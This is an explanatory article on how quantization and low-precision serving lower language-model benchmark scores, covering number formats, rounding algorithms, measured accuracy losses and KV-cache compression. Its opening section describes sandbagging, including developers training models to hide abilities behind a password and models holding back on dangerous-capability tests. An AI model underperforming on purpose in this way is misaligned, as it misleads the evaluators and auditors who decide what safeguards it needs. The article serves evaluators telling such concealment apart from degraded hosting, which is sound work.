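# Quantization and low-precision inference as a cause of low AI benchmark scores

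## Numerical precision, quantization and why a low score raises suspicion

Quantization means storing a machine-learning model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits than the developer used in training. Fewer bits allow fewer distinct values, so each number is rounded to the nearest value available. Companies that run large language models for customers quantize them to cut the memory, time and money each answer takes. The rounding also changes the model, usually a little and sometimes a lot, so a quantized copy can score lower than the original on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks).

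Suppose an evaluator tests a model through a hosting company, and it scores well below what its size and its results on other tests suggested. The host may be running a quantized copy, which is cheaper to run. But the model may also have scored below its ability, either because its developer trained it to do badly on tests of this kind or because the model itself held back. The evaluator can't tell which explanation is right from the score alone.

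### Shortfalls and sandbagging

A *shortfall* is the gap between the score a model gets and the score an evaluator had reason to expect. Sometimes the expectation comes only from scale, since models with more parameters and more training usually do better. The model's results on other benchmarks give a firmer basis. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capability index, and infers each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several of them. The index currently covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A model's place on such an index suggests roughly what it should score on a benchmark of known difficulty, though Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can rank low and still be very capable in its own field.

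Running the same model twice gives the most precise expectation of what it should score. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes such a comparison. The company runs the official copy of a model on its own machines to get a reference score, then expresses the score of each provider's endpoint (the hosted copy that customers reach over the internet) as a percentage of it.

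*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) defines it as strategic underperformance, meaning that the developer or the AI system itself caused the low result intentionally. A developer that wants to avoid rules restricting the release of very capable models could train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) emphasizes concealment and the danger that it misleads developers and auditors about the harm a model could do. Many safety plans base safeguards on the results of dangerous-capability tests, so a model that hides such a capability may reach the public with too few safeguards.

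A host that quantizes a model to save money fits neither definition, because nobody is aiming for a low score and the quantized copy may really be weaker. But if a developer gave evaluators a low-precision copy in order to make the model look less capable, that intent would make it sandbagging under Tice and colleagues' definition.

An evaluator who blames every low score on the host may miss a concealed ability. Suspecting concealment too readily will lead to false accusations against harmless models, as happened to the team looking for sandbagging in the exercise that Taylor and colleagues ran.

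Evaluators often cannot look up which copy of a model they tested. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for verifying hosted models, starts from the fact that a customer cannot see what runs behind an endpoint. The provider could be running a 4-bit or 8-bit copy of a model it advertises at 16 bits, or a smaller model, and either would save it money. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), also about verification, treats undisclosed quantization as a separate class of provider behaviour from swapping in a different model, and adds that it need not imply malicious intent.

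Evaluators with secret test questions are particularly exposed to degraded hosting. According to *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of open and closed systems, several of them run Chinese open models through third-party hosts that promise not to retain data, to keep their questions private. Subtle degradation at such a host is hard to detect and harder to rule out. Hosts also differ in more than precision. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies the choice of provider as the largest source of variation in results, and most of the faults it describes, such as answers cut short and settings that never reached the model, are unrelated to rounding.

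### Which numbers a model uses

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and writes an answer one token at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The serving software then picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. They are arranged in large grids (matrices), stacked in layers, and are the same for every user and every question. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input. At each layer, the hardware multiplies the incoming activations by that layer's weights and passes the result on.

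Attention, the part of each layer that relates the current token to the earlier ones, needs two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value. The software stores these in the *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them at each step, and the model rereads the cache each time it produces a new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text and to the number of requests the machine handles at once. Jokar (2026) points out in the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* that the cache takes up more memory than the weights when there are long texts or many users.

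Engineers can quantize a model's weights, activations and KV cache separately, and they label the result with the number of bits used for each. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. KV8 means an 8-bit cache, and W4A4KV4 means 4 bits for all three.

### Why providers quantize

The most obvious reason to quantize a model is to save memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, has about 117 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they would fill about 234 gigabytes. Holding them would take about three of the 80-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs) common in data centres, before counting the KV cache. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the size of the actual file as 60.8 gibibytes, or about 65 gigabytes, which fits on a single GPU. The file is this small because most of the weights take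 up little more than 4 bits each.

Quantization also speeds up inference. For each token, the hardware has to move the weights it needs from memory to its arithmetic units. When a machine serves few users, this takes longer than the multiplication, so using fewer bytes per weight produces faster answers. Quantizing the weights alone is enough to get that gain. Quantizing the activations as well can speed up the multiplication itself, because recent chips multiply low-precision numbers faster than high-precision ones. Jokar says this helps with processing prompts and serving many requests together, where arithmetic is the bottleneck. Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues at the chip maker AMD note in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) that memory traffic and computation both scale directly with precision.

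### Number formats

Most formats in use are floating-point, which works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits set the power of two, and their number determines the range between the smallest and largest numbers the format can express. The remaining bits, the mantissa, divide the space between one power of two and the next. In the notation of *NestedFP* (2025), E8M7 is a format with 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits.

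E8M7, better known as BF16, is the usual unquantized baseline. Its 7 mantissa bits give it 128 evenly spaced values from 1 up to 2. FP16, another 16-bit format, is E5M10, so it has finer steps but a much smaller range. BF16 has as many exponent bits as the 32-bit format FP32, so very large values rarely overflow it, and *BAPS* (2026) gives this as the reason developers prefer BF16 for training. The most common FP8 format is E4M3, which has only 8 steps between consecutive powers of two.

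| Format | Bits per value | Values it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | floating point, 8 exponent and 7 mantissa bits |
| FP8 | 8 | floating point, usually 4 exponent and 3 mantissa bits |
| INT8 | 8 | up to 256 evenly spaced levels |
| INT4 | 4 | up to 16 evenly spaced levels |
| NF4 | 4 | 16 levels, closer together near zero |
| MXFP4 | 4, plus a scale shared by 32 values | floating point, 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit |

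The integer formats, INT8 and INT4, store whole numbers and rely on a step size to turn them back into weights or activations. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give the usual formula. For a set of values and a format with b bits, the step size is

s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

where max and min are the largest and smallest values in the set. To store a value x, the software divides it by s, rounds to the nearest whole number and adds a fixed whole number z, the zero-point, which shifts negative results into the range from 0 to 2^b − 1. Anything that still falls outside that range goes to its nearest end. To recover the value, the software subtracts z from the stored code q and multiplies by s:

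q = round(x / s) + z, and the recovered value is s × (q − z)

If a model's weights run from −0.3 to 0.3, the step is 0.6 / 15 = 0.04 at 4 bits and 0.6 / 255, or about 0.0024, at 8 bits. A weight of 0.13 is 3.25 steps from zero at 4 bits, which rounds to 3. With a zero-point of 8, the software stores this as the code 11 and later reads it back as 0.12. At 8 bits it reads the same weight back as roughly 0.1294. Within the range, rounding moves a value by at most half a step, so the largest error here is 0.02 at 4 bits and about 0.0012 at 8 bits.

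The step size has to be stored too, and storing a separate one for every weight would cancel the memory savings, so neighbouring values share one. Liu and colleagues use groups of 128 for weights. A single extreme value enlarges the step for its whole group, and much of the work in quantization goes into limiting the resulting loss of precision.

The other two 4-bit formats space their levels unevenly. NF4 places its 16 levels according to a bell curve, with more of them near zero, where most weights lie. The software has to look up each level in a table, so NF4 can't use the fastest matrix hardware. MXFP4 is a floating-point format whose only values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Every block of 32 values shares a scale, which must be a power of two. The scale takes 8 bits, or a quarter of a bit per value, which brings MXFP4 to 4.25 bits per value. NVFP4,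 a similar format from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses smaller blocks of 16 and a more finely graded scale, and takes about 4.5 bits per value.

The standard rule that Frumkin and colleagues set out gives a scale of one sixteenth for a block whose largest weight is 0.3. The weight of 0.13 becomes 0.125, closer than INT4 brought it. The weight of 0.3 falls between the levels 0.25 and 0.375 and rounds to 0.25, a larger error than under INT4, which would have rounded it to 0.28. Two formats with the same number of bits can therefore produce different errors on the same weights, so "4-bit" does not fully describe how a host runs a model.

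### Rounding after training and training with rounding

*Post-training quantization* rounds the numbers in a finished model, with little or no further training. At most, it needs a small sample of text, which the software uses to estimate the range of values to expect. Anyone who can download the weights can do it. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene et al., 2026) describes it as the more common choice in practice because retraining a large model is so expensive.

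*Quantization-aware training* simulates the rounding while the model is still learning, so that the model learns to work with the coarse values it will have in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes one version. The training software keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits. At each step it rounds a copy of them to MXFP4 and runs the model on the rounded values. It then calculates how those values should change to reduce the model's errors, and applies the change to the master copy as though no rounding had taken place. If the calculation took the rounding into account, training would stall, because a tiny change in a master weight usually leaves its rounded value the same and so has no effect on the errors. Small changes instead accumulate in the master copy until they are large enough to change a weight's rounded value.

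DeepSeek did this during post-training, the later stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. When the model generated answers for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), it ran on real 4-bit weights rather than simulated ones, so the rewards were based on the quantized model's behaviour. Post-training quantization, which is applied after training has finished, gives the model no such chance to adapt. Two models labelled "MXFP4" can therefore perform quite differently, depending on which method was used.

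### Native precision

A model's *native precision* is the precision in which its developer released the weights and recommends running them. This used to be nearly always 16 bits, so a 4-bit copy was a reduced version of the original, but a 4-bit model can now be the original. OpenAI post-trained the gpt-oss models with most of their weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, and published them in that form. Artificial Analysis lists reference set-ups for six models, and only one of them runs entirely in BF16.

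A native 4-bit release usually stores some of its weights in more than 4 bits. gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's model are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The experts make up most of the file and tolerate rounding relatively well, so developers store them in 4 bits and keep more sensitive parts, such as attention, at 8 or 16. A host that also rounded those parts to 4 bits could still call its copy "4-bit", but it would be running the model below native precision.

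A higher number of bits also doesn't guarantee a better copy. Software can convert MXFP4 weights to BF16 without loss, because BF16 can express every MXFP4 value, but the conversion adds no detail. To find out whether a host has degraded a model, an evaluator therefore has to compare the served precision with the native one. MXFP4 is the native format for the expert weights of gpt-oss-120b, but converting a model that was trained and released in BF16 to MXFP4 discards nearly three quarters of the bits.

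## How rounding weights and activations changes a model's answers

A quantized model gives a different answer only if rounding changes at least one of the tokens it picks. Each rounded weight is off by very little, and most of the errors cancel out. The remaining error is more likely to change a token when the rounding is coarser or when the model was already close to picking another token.

### From a rounded weight to a different token

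Each number that a layer passes on is a sum. The hardware multiplies every incoming activation x by a weight w and adds up the products. If rounding turns each weight w into ŵ, the sum changes by

(ŵ₁ − w₁)x₁ + (ŵ₂ − w₂)x₂ + …

Rounding up is about as common as rounding down, so in a sum of several thousand products the errors mostly cancel. The remaining error depends heavily on the activations, because each weight's error is multiplied by the corresponding activation. An error of 0.01 in a weight changes the output by 0.01 if the activation is 1, and by 0.5 if the activation is 50.

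The next layer works with these slightly wrong numbers and adds errors from its own weights. After the last layer, the model has a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding, the simplest rule for picking a token, takes the one with the highest logit. The *margin* is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits.

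Suppose the unquantized model gives "therefore" a logit of 12.0 and "however" 11.8, a margin of 0.2. If rounding lowers the first by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.15, the model writes "however". If the margin had been 5, the same shifts would not have changed the word. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that a token changes when rounding raises some competitor's logit, relative to the leader's, by more than the gap between them.

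Du and colleagues ran the same models in BF16 and in FP16. Although both formats have 16 bits, between 49% and 100% of greedy answers differed, depending on the model and benchmark. In one small model, the median margin where answers split was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 in answers that stayed the same. One changed token often changed the rest of the answer, because the model continues from what it has already written.

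Four-bit rounding causes larger shifts, but it also mostly changes tokens where the model's top choices were almost equally likely. *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) tracked the two most likely tokens through a piece of text and found that their probabilities were almost the same at 16 and 4 bits. The choice changed at the few points where the two probabilities were nearly equal. On competition-style mathematics problems, *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the original model's uncertainty about the next token and the quantized copy's divergence from the original.

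At a near tie, rounding amounts to a coin toss. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined two models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. With 4-bit weights and activations, tokens with a margin below 0.1 changed 47% of the time in one model and 51% in the other. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found the same balance in 19 open models, where compression reduced a narrow margin about as often as it widened it. From this Felicio derives an approximation for mild rounding:

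share of tokens changed ≈ ½ × (density of margins near zero) × (average shift in the margin)

The estimate includes a factor of one half because only a shift towards the runner-up can change the token. If a tenth of all positions have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rounding shifts the margin by an average of 0.2 in either direction, about 1% of tokens change. More tokens will therefore change in a text with many small margins than in a predictable one at the same precision. The approximation fails under very coarse rounding. With 2-bit weights, 94% to 100% of choices changed in Felicio's tests.

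Coarse rounding can also overturn choices that were not close. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested quantized reward models, which score answers, and measured each model's typical rounding noise. At least 88.9% of the changed verdicts had margins within twice that noise. The same calculation was less accurate for language models acting as judges. For one 3-billion-parameter judge at INT4, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would change, but 37.6% did.

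Rounding can change a model's tokens without making its answers worse. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) fed identical text to the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and to a carefully quantized copy. The two disagreed at 124 of 6,531 positions (1.9%), and every difference was stylistic, such as a synonym or a punctuation mark. In Du and colleagues' comparison, two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the same program token for token on only 26.2% of coding problems, but they passed or failed together on 97.6%. Correctness changed more often on grade-school word problems, where changing the 16-bit format switched that model's final answer between right and wrong 19% of the time.

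### What one extreme value does

The average shift in the margin depends on the step size, and a single outlier can make the step much larger. In the earlier example, a group of weights ran from −0.3 to 0.3, which gave a 4-bit step of 0.04. Adding one weight of 3.0 to the group widens the range to 3.3 and increases the step to 3.3 / 15 = 0.22.

The software still reads the outlier back fairly accurately, as 3.08. But the other weights, which previously had 16 levels, now have only three: −0.22, 0 and 0.22. Every weight between −0.11 and 0.11 becomes zero. The software now reads the weight of 0.13 back as 0.22 instead of 0.12.

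At 8 bits, the same outlier gives a step of 3.3 / 255, or about 0.013, which leaves more than 40 levels for the ordinary weights. This is a large part of why careless rounding often does little harm at 8 bits but a lot at 4.

### Rounding weights more carefully

The simplest remedy is to give small groups of weights their own scales. If a row of 4,096 weights shares a single scale, one outlier makes the rounding coarser for all the others. With groups of 128, it affects only the other 127 weights in its group. A 16-bit scale for each group adds an eighth of a bit per weight, so quantization still saves almost as much memory.

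Software can also clip the outlier by setting a narrower range and rounding anything outside it to the nearest end. Clipping to the old range of −0.3 to 0.3 would restore the step of 0.04, but it would store the weight of 3.0 as 0.28. The best range usually lies between the two extremes, and finding it matters most with few bits. *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization* (2026) compared five rules for choosing the scale and found the largest differences at 2 and 3 bits. With groups of 128, the differences shrank faster as bits were added.

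*GPTQ*, one of the most widely used rounding algorithms, adjusts later weights to make up for the errors from rounding earlier ones. It runs sample text through the model and records how the inputs to each layer vary together. Then it rounds each layer's weights in sequence, and after each weight it adjusts the remaining ones so that the layer's output changes as little as possible.

Suppose three weights of 0.13 always receive the same input, so that only their total, 0.39, matters. With a step of 0.04, plain rounding turns each into 0.12, for a total of 0.36. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.12 and spreads the missing 0.01 over the other two, which become 0.135. The second also rounds to 0.12, and the missing 0.015 raises the third to 0.15, which rounds to 0.16. The total is now 0.40, an error of 0.01 instead of 0.03, even though the third weight is further from its original value than with plain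 rounding.

*AWQ*, short for activation-aware weight quantization, protects the weights that large activations multiply. Before rounding, it multiplies those weights by a factor such as 2 and divides the matching activations by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged. As long as the enlarged weights don't stretch the range of their group, the largest rounding error is still half a step. But the halved activation multiplies that error, so the error affects the output half as much.

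### Why activations are harder to round

Weights are fixed, so whoever quantizes a model can spend hours deciding how to round them. Activations are computed only after a prompt arrives, so the software has to round them while the user waits and has little time to do more than find the largest value and set a scale.

Activations also have worse outliers than weights. Some are up to 100 times larger than the average, according to the background section of *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025). Suppose one of a token's activations is 60 and the rest lie between −1 and 1. The 8-bit step is then 61 / 255, or about 0.24, so the ordinary activations share only nine of the 256 levels. Even 8 bits can therefore be too few for activations if nothing is done about the outliers.

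The large values tend to appear in the same few channels (fixed positions in the list of activations) whatever the input. A separate scale for each channel would isolate them, but ordinary integer hardware adds up the products from all channels before it can apply a scale. *SmoothQuant* instead uses the same kind of rescaling as AWQ. It finds the outlier channels in advance from sample text, divides their activations by a factor, and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. Dividing by 8 turns the activation of 60 into 7.5, and the ordinary activations then have about 60 levels. However, some weights become eight times larger and harder to round, so the factor has to be a compromise between rounding error in the activations and in the weights.

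*Rotations* spread an outlier over many channels. The software replaces each activation with a mixture of several and applies the reverse mixing to the weights, so the output would be exactly the same without rounding. One rotation turns four activations of 8, 0, 0 and 0 into 4, 4, 4 and 4, halving the largest value. QuaRot uses random rotations, while SpinQuant uses rotations learned from sample text.

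Rotations work well with INT4 but can reduce accuracy with MXFP4. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats*, rounded both the weights and the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to MXFP4. Plain rounding to the nearest value preserved 95.0% of the BF16 model's average accuracy. Of the rotation methods, QuaRot on its own preserved 88.8% and SpinQuant 87.3%. This is probably because MXFP4 already confines an outlier to its block of 32 values, and a rotation across the whole layer spreads it into every block. FlatQuant, which learns a more flexible transformation that can also shrink values, did better than plain rounding, at 96.6%.

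### Measured losses at 8 and 4 bits

Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the three sizes of Meta's open Llama 3.1 models. All five authors work for Red Hat, which sells software for serving models and benefits if customers trust quantization, but they published scores for each task. The table shows how much of the BF16 model's average score each version kept on an easier and a harder collection of tests.

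| Model size | Tests | FP8 weights and activations | INT8 weights and activations | INT4 weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | easier | 99.3% | 100.3% | 98.7% |
| 8 billion | harder | 101.2% | 101.5% | 96.1% |
| 70 billion | easier | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 70 billion | harder | 100.0% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| 405 billion | easier | 100.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| 405 billion | harder | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |

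Figures above 100% are mostly noise, and they help show how much weight to give a one-point difference. Kurtić and colleagues conclude that FP8 is effectively lossless, that INT8 lowers scores by 1% to 3% per task on average, and that INT4 weights with 16-bit activations are about as good as INT8. The last result is consistent with activations being difficult to round. At 70 and 405 billion parameters, keeping activations at 16 bits made up for using half as many bits per weight.

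These losses are for carefully tuned copies. An earlier study had reported a 10-point drop for the 405-billion-parameter model at INT8, which Kurtić and colleagues reduced to 0.7 points with a better choice of algorithm and settings. For INT4 weights, AWQ and GPTQ scored nearly the same on academic tests, but on chat and coding tasks GPTQ scored 2.9 points higher for the smallest model and 0.8 points higher for the 70-billion-parameter one. An advertised "INT8" or "INT4" label therefore gives little information about how carefully a host quantized the model.

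Zhang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese technology company Huawei, tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in the microscaling formats, MXFP8 and MXFP4. They simulated the low-precision arithmetic in software. On five short multiple-choice tests, Huawei's own 7-billion-parameter model, rounded with GPTQ, kept these shares of its BF16 accuracy:

| Weights | Activations | Share of BF16 accuracy |
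|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8-bit | 98.5% |
| 4-bit | 16-bit | 97.4% |
| 4-bit | 8-bit | 97.0% |
| 4-bit | 4-bit | 93.3% |

Once the weights are at 4 bits, reducing the activations from 16 bits to 8 makes little further difference, so Zhang and colleagues identify the 4-bit weights as the main bottleneck. But this holds only as long as the activations have at least 8 bits. Reducing them from 8 bits to 4 lowered the score by another 3.7 points, a larger drop than rounding the weights to 4 bits had caused.

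Part of the loss comes from MXFP4's coarse power-of-two scale. The standard scaling rule puts the largest value in a block between 4 and 8, but the format's highest level is 6, so anything above 6 is cut to 6. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues multiply the values by three quarters before rounding and leave the scale unchanged, so a value of 8 becomes 6 and fits. With plain rounding of both weights and activations, this change raised the average accuracy of Huawei's model from 52.4% to 56.8%.

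### What an average score can hide

Quantization can change a model's answers without changing its average score. If it makes 5% of the answers wrong and corrects another 5%, the score stays the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains why these changes can roughly balance, even though most models have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. The gap in probability between the model's chosen option and the runner-up is larger when the choice is correct, so right answers are less likely to change. Wrong answers are often near ties and change easily, sometimes to the right option.

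An average score can also hide a concentrated loss. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) studied quantized agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, and found that quantization mostly made existing failures more frequent. Only 0.18% of failures were of a new kind. For example, the original Gemma-4 already tended to call plausible tools that did not exist, and quantized copies did so more often. A test suite will show almost no loss if it rarely includes situations where the model could make its usual mistake.

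Many of the tests behind these averages also require only short answers. In a multiple-choice test, the model makes one decision per question, so a changed token has no later reasoning to affect. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* measured a rate of 1.9% changed tokens. At that rate, a 20-token answer would contain 0.4 changed tokens on average, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would contain 190. Most would be harmless, but one can be enough to make the final answer wrong. Kurtić and colleagues did include code, long documents and reasoning models, but they left out the KV cache and did not examine languages other than English in any depth.

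Scores near the level of guessing are also uninformative about the effect of quantization, because the model has very little ability to lose. On one set of hard science questions, the smallest Llama model scored 3.7 on a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100. Its FP8 copy happened to score higher, at 5.7.

Studies of average scores suggest that if a large model falls 15 points short on a short English test, competent FP8 rounding is very unlikely to be the reason. They provide much less evidence about a 15-point shortfall on a task that takes thousands of tokens to solve.

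### What predicts the size of the loss

The number of bits matters most, and performance doesn't fall evenly as bits are removed. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse quantized models became at predicting correct solutions. With plain rounding, the decline was small at 4 bits or more and large at 3. At 3 bits, it also grew with the size of the groups of values that shared a scale, while at 4 and 5 bits group size hardly mattered.

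The choice of rounding algorithm matters more at lower bit widths. *Optimal Post-Training Quantization Scales and Where to Find Them* (2026) rounded a 3-billion-parameter Llama model whose average accuracy in BF16 was 62.0%. Scales based on the largest value in each group of 16 gave 60.3% at 4 bits, 50.7% at 3 and 32.3% at 2. One of the more careful rules for choosing the scales gave 61.9%, 59.8% and 44.3%, which are gains of 1.6, 9.1 and 12.0 points.

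Larger models usually lose less accuracy when quantized. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters under six quantization methods. Accuracy rose steadily with the total number of bits (parameters multiplied by bits per parameter). By that measure, a 16-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is the same size as a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

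The role of training data is more contested. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models and rounded their weights with GPTQ. They measured the effect on the validation loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it was not trained on. The increase caused by rounding followed the formula

δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the bits per weight after rounding. The constants C, a, b and c come from fitting the formula to the results. Because a and b turned out similar, the increase depends roughly on the number of training tokens per parameter. The exponential means that each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor.

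Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. Past a certain point, further training would make the quantized model worse. This would be a problem for small modern models such as Llama-3-8B, which was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. The usual guideline for using training compute efficiently is about 20.

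*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training) of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Its formula also fits the effect of the bits, but as a power instead of an exponential:

δ = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

According to this formula, doubling the training data raises the loss from rounding by 44%, and making the model ten times larger lowers it by 41%. Rounding to 3 bits instead of 4 makes the loss almost five times greater.

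Later tests cast doubt on the claim about data. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) followed open models of up to 32 billion parameters, some trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the error from 4-bit rounding rose early in training and then stayed fairly flat for about 10 trillion tokens. It rose sharply only when the developers reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally do this at the end of training because it improves the unquantized model.

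Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own small models. Runs of 10 to 100 billion tokens ended with about the same rounding error once the learning rate had come down. They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with two learning-rate schedules. With the original schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training, the error again grew with the amount of data. With a schedule that keeps the rate constant until near the end, the error grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one. The growth in error that the 2024 formulas tie to the amount of data therefore seems to have come largely from the learning rate.

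One hypothesis is that a low learning rate lets the model settle where even small changes to its weights harm its performance more. Averaging the weights from several points in training, or from several training runs, reduced the error from rounding.

A model's size and training data are not enough for an evaluator to calculate how much quantization should degrade it. When Cheng and colleagues applied the same 4-bit rounding to twelve public models, the largest change in loss was about a hundred times the smallest. Their best prediction for a model they had not measured was usually the median of other models at the same setting. Because models vary so much, that median is a weak guide to any one of them, and the reliable way to find out how much quantization degrades a model is to quantize it and run the test.

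## What happens when the KV cache is compressed

A host can save memory by compressing the KV cache while leaving the model's weights at native precision. The model rereads the cache for every new token, so one bad entry can affect every later token.

### Why providers compress the cache

Attention works through several *heads* in parallel. Each layer has a number of KV heads, and each of these stores one key and one value per token. A single token therefore takes up this many bytes:

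2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

For each token, the KV cache stores a key and a value in every KV head of every layer, and the head size is how many numbers each contains. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. In BF16, at 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 327,680 bytes (320 KiB) per token. For a text of 128K (131,072) tokens it takes 40 GiB, about half the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU. At 8 bits it takes 20 GiB and at 4 bits 10 GiB, plus a little for the quantization scales.

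Each request needs its own cache, so thirty-two requests of that length would need 1,280 GiB. *Kitty* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure, nearly ten times the size of the weights. Long answers fill the cache just as long prompts do. The cache for four 32,000-token chains of reasoning from the small model Qwen3-8B takes more memory than the model's weights (Li, 2026, *Spend Bytes on Breadth*).

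With a smaller cache per request, one GPU can handle more requests at once. *ThinKV* (Ramachandran, Neseem and colleagues, 2025) compressed the cache of an 8-billion-parameter model enough for a single GPU to handle 290 requests at a time instead of 13 and produce nearly 16 times as many tokens per second.

The software can compress the cache by rounding every entry to fewer bits, which makes the record of every token less precise. It can also *evict* (delete) the entries of tokens that it rates as unimportant, which leaves the remaining entries exact. Some methods, including ThinKV, do both.

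### Why keys are harder to round than values

To produce a new token, each head computes a *query*, a list of numbers as long as a key. It multiplies the query by each stored key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each earlier token. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the stored values. An error in a value distorts only that token's contribution, but an error in a key changes the token's weight and, because the weights add up to 1, the weight of every other token too.

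Keys also have worse outliers than values do. Xia and colleagues plotted the keys of Qwen3-8B and found that a few channels had large numbers for token after token. Suppose one channel always lies between 55 and 65 and the others lie between −1 and 1. If all the numbers in one token's key share a 4-bit scale, the step is about 61 / 15, or 4.1, and every number in the other channels rounds to zero. If each channel instead has its own scale, shared by a group of tokens, the step is 10 / 15 = 0.67 in the large channel and 2 / 15 = 0.13 in the others.

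Values have no such fixed outlier channels, so one scale per token suits them better. KIVI, a 2024 method that many later ones build on, therefore sets scales per channel for keys and per token for values. Each channel's scale covers a group of tokens, often 128, so the software keeps the newest tokens at 16 bits until the group is full.

Even with these scales, compressing keys does more damage than compressing values. *KVarN* (Muller, Bich and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 98% of the largest 5% of rounding errors in the cache of Llama-3.1-8B under KIVI's scheme were in keys. Extra bits also help more when they go to keys. In tests by Xia and colleagues on a set of algebra problems, Qwen3-8B scored 87.9% with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values and 82.5% with 2-bit keys and 4-bit values, compared with 88.3% with a 16-bit cache.

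A poor choice of scale can ruin even an 8-bit cache. In one 7-billion-parameter model that Li tested, some key channels have large constant offsets, with values reaching about 430. Storing the keys in FP8 with a single scale for all channels made the model's output collapse. Around 400, neighbouring FP8 values are roughly 30 apart, so rounding erases smaller differences between tokens. Li restored normal output in the same low-precision formats by subtracting each channel's average before rounding.

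Software bugs can lower scores as much. The public code for the RDKV method mishandled key channels whose values all had the same sign within a block of tokens. With that code, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0% on the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem competition math exam. After Li fixed the bug, the model scored 31.7% at one memory budget and 35.8% at a larger one.

### How errors build up

When an attention head uses a rounded key, its output is slightly wrong. The next layer computes its keys and values from that output, so they already contain an error before the software rounds them. The software stores them with both errors, and the model uses them to process every later token, so the errors also affect those tokens' keys and values.

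Many tests of cache compression miss this because they feed the model a long finished text, round the cache in one pass, and then ask a short question. Muller and colleagues instead split a text into blocks and rounded the cache after each one, so the model processed every later block from an already rounded cache. The error in the attention outputs accumulated as the text got longer.

They traced the accumulation mainly to tokens whose keys come back with the wrong magnitude. A key can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction, and the squared error from rounding splits into a part for each:

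‖k − k̂‖² = (‖k‖ − ‖k̂‖)² + 2‖k‖‖k̂‖(1 − cos θ)

Here k is the original key, k̂ is the rounded key, ‖k‖ is the length of k, and θ is the angle between k and k̂. The first term is the error in length, and the second is the error in direction. In the cases with the largest errors, most of the error came from the length term.

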